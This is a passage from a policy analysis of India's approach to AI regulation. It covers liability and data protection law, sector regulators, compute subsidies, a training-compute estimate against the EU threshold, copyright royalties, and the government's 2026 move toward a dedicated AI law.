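The penalty may also be weak against AI companies. Under section 79 of the IT Act, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, and a platform that breaks the rules can lose this protection. But the guidelines committee thinks the protection probably does not cover many AI systems that generate or modify content themselves. If so, the companies that provide those systems have no protection to lose. They could still face an ordinary lawsuit, as they could before the labelling rules.

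The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 comes closer to regulating the model itself. It applies to a developer that collects personal data for training, whatever the model is later used for, and the maximum fine for poor security is ₹2.5 billion. However, it excludes data that people have made public themselves. If a job applicant posts her CV on an open website, a laboratory may be able to train on it without asking her. The committee lists the scope of this exemption among the unresolved questions.

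Sector regulators add duties for the businesses they supervise. Since 2025 the securities regulator has held investment firms responsible for the AI tools they use, including those bought from others. In October 2026 the telecoms regulator proposed that telecom companies adopt risk-based AI policies, approve systems before use and report serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). Telecom companies would then have to assess models whose developers had no duty to give them information.

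The table shows what Indian law requires on six matters.

| Matter | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data used for training | Model developer, among others | Law passed in 2023; most duties from May 2027 |
| Copyrighted works used for training | Model developer | Existing law disputed in court; royalties proposed |
| Synthetic images, audio and video | Services that create them and platforms that carry them | Binding since February 2026 |
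| Cyber incidents | Organisation whose systems are affected | Binding since 2022; report within six hours |
| AI in telecom networks | Telecom company | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Model developer | Voluntary |

If criminals used an AI laboratory's model to break into a hospital in Mumbai, the hospital would have six hours to report the attack to CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. That is much less than the five days that the EU's Code of Practice gives a model provider. But the laboratory's own systems would be unharmed, so it would probably not have to report anything, even if it had found the criminals' accounts. CERT-In might therefore never learn which model the criminals had used.

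Existing law also covers everyday harms unevenly. Indian labour law forbids employers to discriminate against women in recruitment, but India has no general statute against discrimination by private employers on grounds such as caste or religion, although narrower laws may apply. A hiring tool that marked down applicants whose surnames suggested a low caste might therefore not be clearly illegal. This gap is in application-level law, and a duty on model developers would not fill it.

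### Home-grown models and foreign dependence

The government's main reasons for restraint are economic. It wants farmers, clinics and small firms to use AI, and some of the models to be Indian. Only a few companies have the chips and data to build the strongest models, and almost none are Indian.

A white paper by Jain and Thakur, two policy staff in the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, gives the fullest account of this thinking, although the office does not treat it as formal policy. They argue that foreign models represent Indian languages and culture poorly, and that any bias in such a model passes into every product built on it. Their main answer is to build Indian models. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme, spends 44% of its roughly ₹104 billion budget on computing power. By December 2025 it offered more than 38,000 chips at ₹65 an hour. It has chosen twelve groups to build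 models, ranging from a small Hindi model to a planned system with up to a trillion parameters.

Strict rules could burden these developers, but a threshold like the EU's would spare most of them. Sarvam AI, a start-up, launched a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Even if the model used all of them for each token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

6 × (1.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

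That is just below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. On the same assumptions, the trillion-parameter system would exceed the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. So a law limited to the most capable models would apply mainly to foreign laboratories at first, and to an Indian one only once it had caught up.

The government can already influence Indian developers without a law, because it could make safety tests a condition of subsidised computing. The training run in this example would take about 6.6 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and the developer would pay roughly ₹430 million at the subsidised rate. Such a condition would not affect foreign laboratories that train their models elsewhere, so the government has the most influence over the models that are least likely to be dangerous.

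The subsidies also create a conflict of interest, because the government could own part of a company whose model its safety institute might need to criticise. According to the guidelines, the government can cover up to 25% of the first four developers' computing costs, 40% of it as grants and 60% in return for shares. For a developer with computing costs of ₹1 billion, that would mean up to ₹100 million in grants and ₹150 million in exchange for shares.

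Jain and Thakur are more willing than the guidelines committee to place responsibility on model developers. They write that accountability "cannot be limited to the downstream application developer", and cite the EU's duty to document models for downstream companies as an example of what other governments require. But they do not recommend a similar law for India, and rely mostly on transparency reports and benchmarks.

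Jain and Thakur describe an Indian benchmark that tests for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups, which researchers have run on 14 popular models. A test written in California might include no questions about caste. Jain and Thakur suggest that government buyers could use such benchmarks to decide which models qualify for public contracts. That would give foreign developers a commercial reason to improve their models, but only on the qualities the benchmarks measure. The benchmarks they describe mostly cover language, culture and fairness, so assessing a model's ability to break into computer networks would require a different test.

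India's most direct proposed duty on model developers concerns copyright. A committee under the industry department has proposed letting developers train on any work they can lawfully access, without asking the owner. Once a developer earned money from the model, it would pay royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee, and a central body would distribute them. This would be a full model-level rule, and India may adopt it before requiring developers to test their models for cyberattack risks. The guidelines committee had leaned towards an exception for text and data mining, which is closer to Japanese law and more favourable to developers.

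### Thin guidelines and the option of a later law

The most serious criticism of the guidelines is that outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer had followed them. The committee does not specify what a transparency report must contain, how often developers should publish one or which tests it should describe. A developer could therefore claim to have complied whether it published 200 pages of test results or one page of general assurances.

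The committee would reply that Parliament can pass a law when the risks require one, and that voluntary measures could meanwhile show which rules work. This approach is reasonable, and it spares small firms from paying to comply with rules that turn out to be useless.

But it depends on the government noticing when the risks have changed. The committee proposes a national database of AI incidents for this purpose, to which companies would report without fear of penalties. It made the working database a medium-term task, to come after the voluntary measures that the database was supposed to help judge. Companies also might not report. Some refused to answer the Japanese government's questions despite a statutory duty to cooperate, and India's guidelines have even less legal force.

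An AI law could also take years to bind developers after Parliament passes it. Parliament passed the data protection law in August 2023, but the government published the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most of them. On the same timetable, an AI bill passed in mid-2027 would begin to bind developers in early 2031. The government could shorten this delay by drafting a few simple duties in advance, such as reporting serious incidents.

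### The change of course in 2026

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage. On 3 July 2026, however, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that existing law had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", The Pioneer reported. He gave no date for such a law. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, linked this change in position to worries about cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

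Two weeks later Krishnan gave a further reason. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of regulation but was now regulating access to certain frontier models. If so, India had less reason to fear that its own rules would drive developers away. Krishnan wanted "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

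On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It would focus on safety and deepfakes, and he expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that demanded a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change or set out any draft duties.

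The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concern about AI and encryption.

Japan changed its approach at about the same time and has made much more progress. Its officials identified a specific failure of the existing law and, within a month, had outlined narrow new duties. India's ministers have spoken of deepfakes, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight, but have not said whether a law would cover models, applications or both. A consultation paper could help narrow the scope, but it could also lead to a broad law on AI use that duplicates the work of the telecoms and securities regulators and places no duties on AI laboratories.

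The reason for the delay suggests that MeitY may be thinking about models. Officials can deal with deepfakes by tightening the IT Rules, as they have already done. Tightening those rules wouldn't work for a model that finds weaknesses in encryption, because its developer runs no social media platform and the people misusing it would not label their work. If advanced models are the real reason for the delay, the ministry will find it hard to keep to its principle of regulating only applications.

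India could take a first step that puts little burden on Indian developers. The largest foreign laboratories already write safety reports for the European authorities, and India could require any company whose models exceed a high capability threshold to send AISI the same report and notify it of serious incidents. India is ChatGPT's second-largest market, so OpenAI would be unlikely to leave over having to send a report it had already written.
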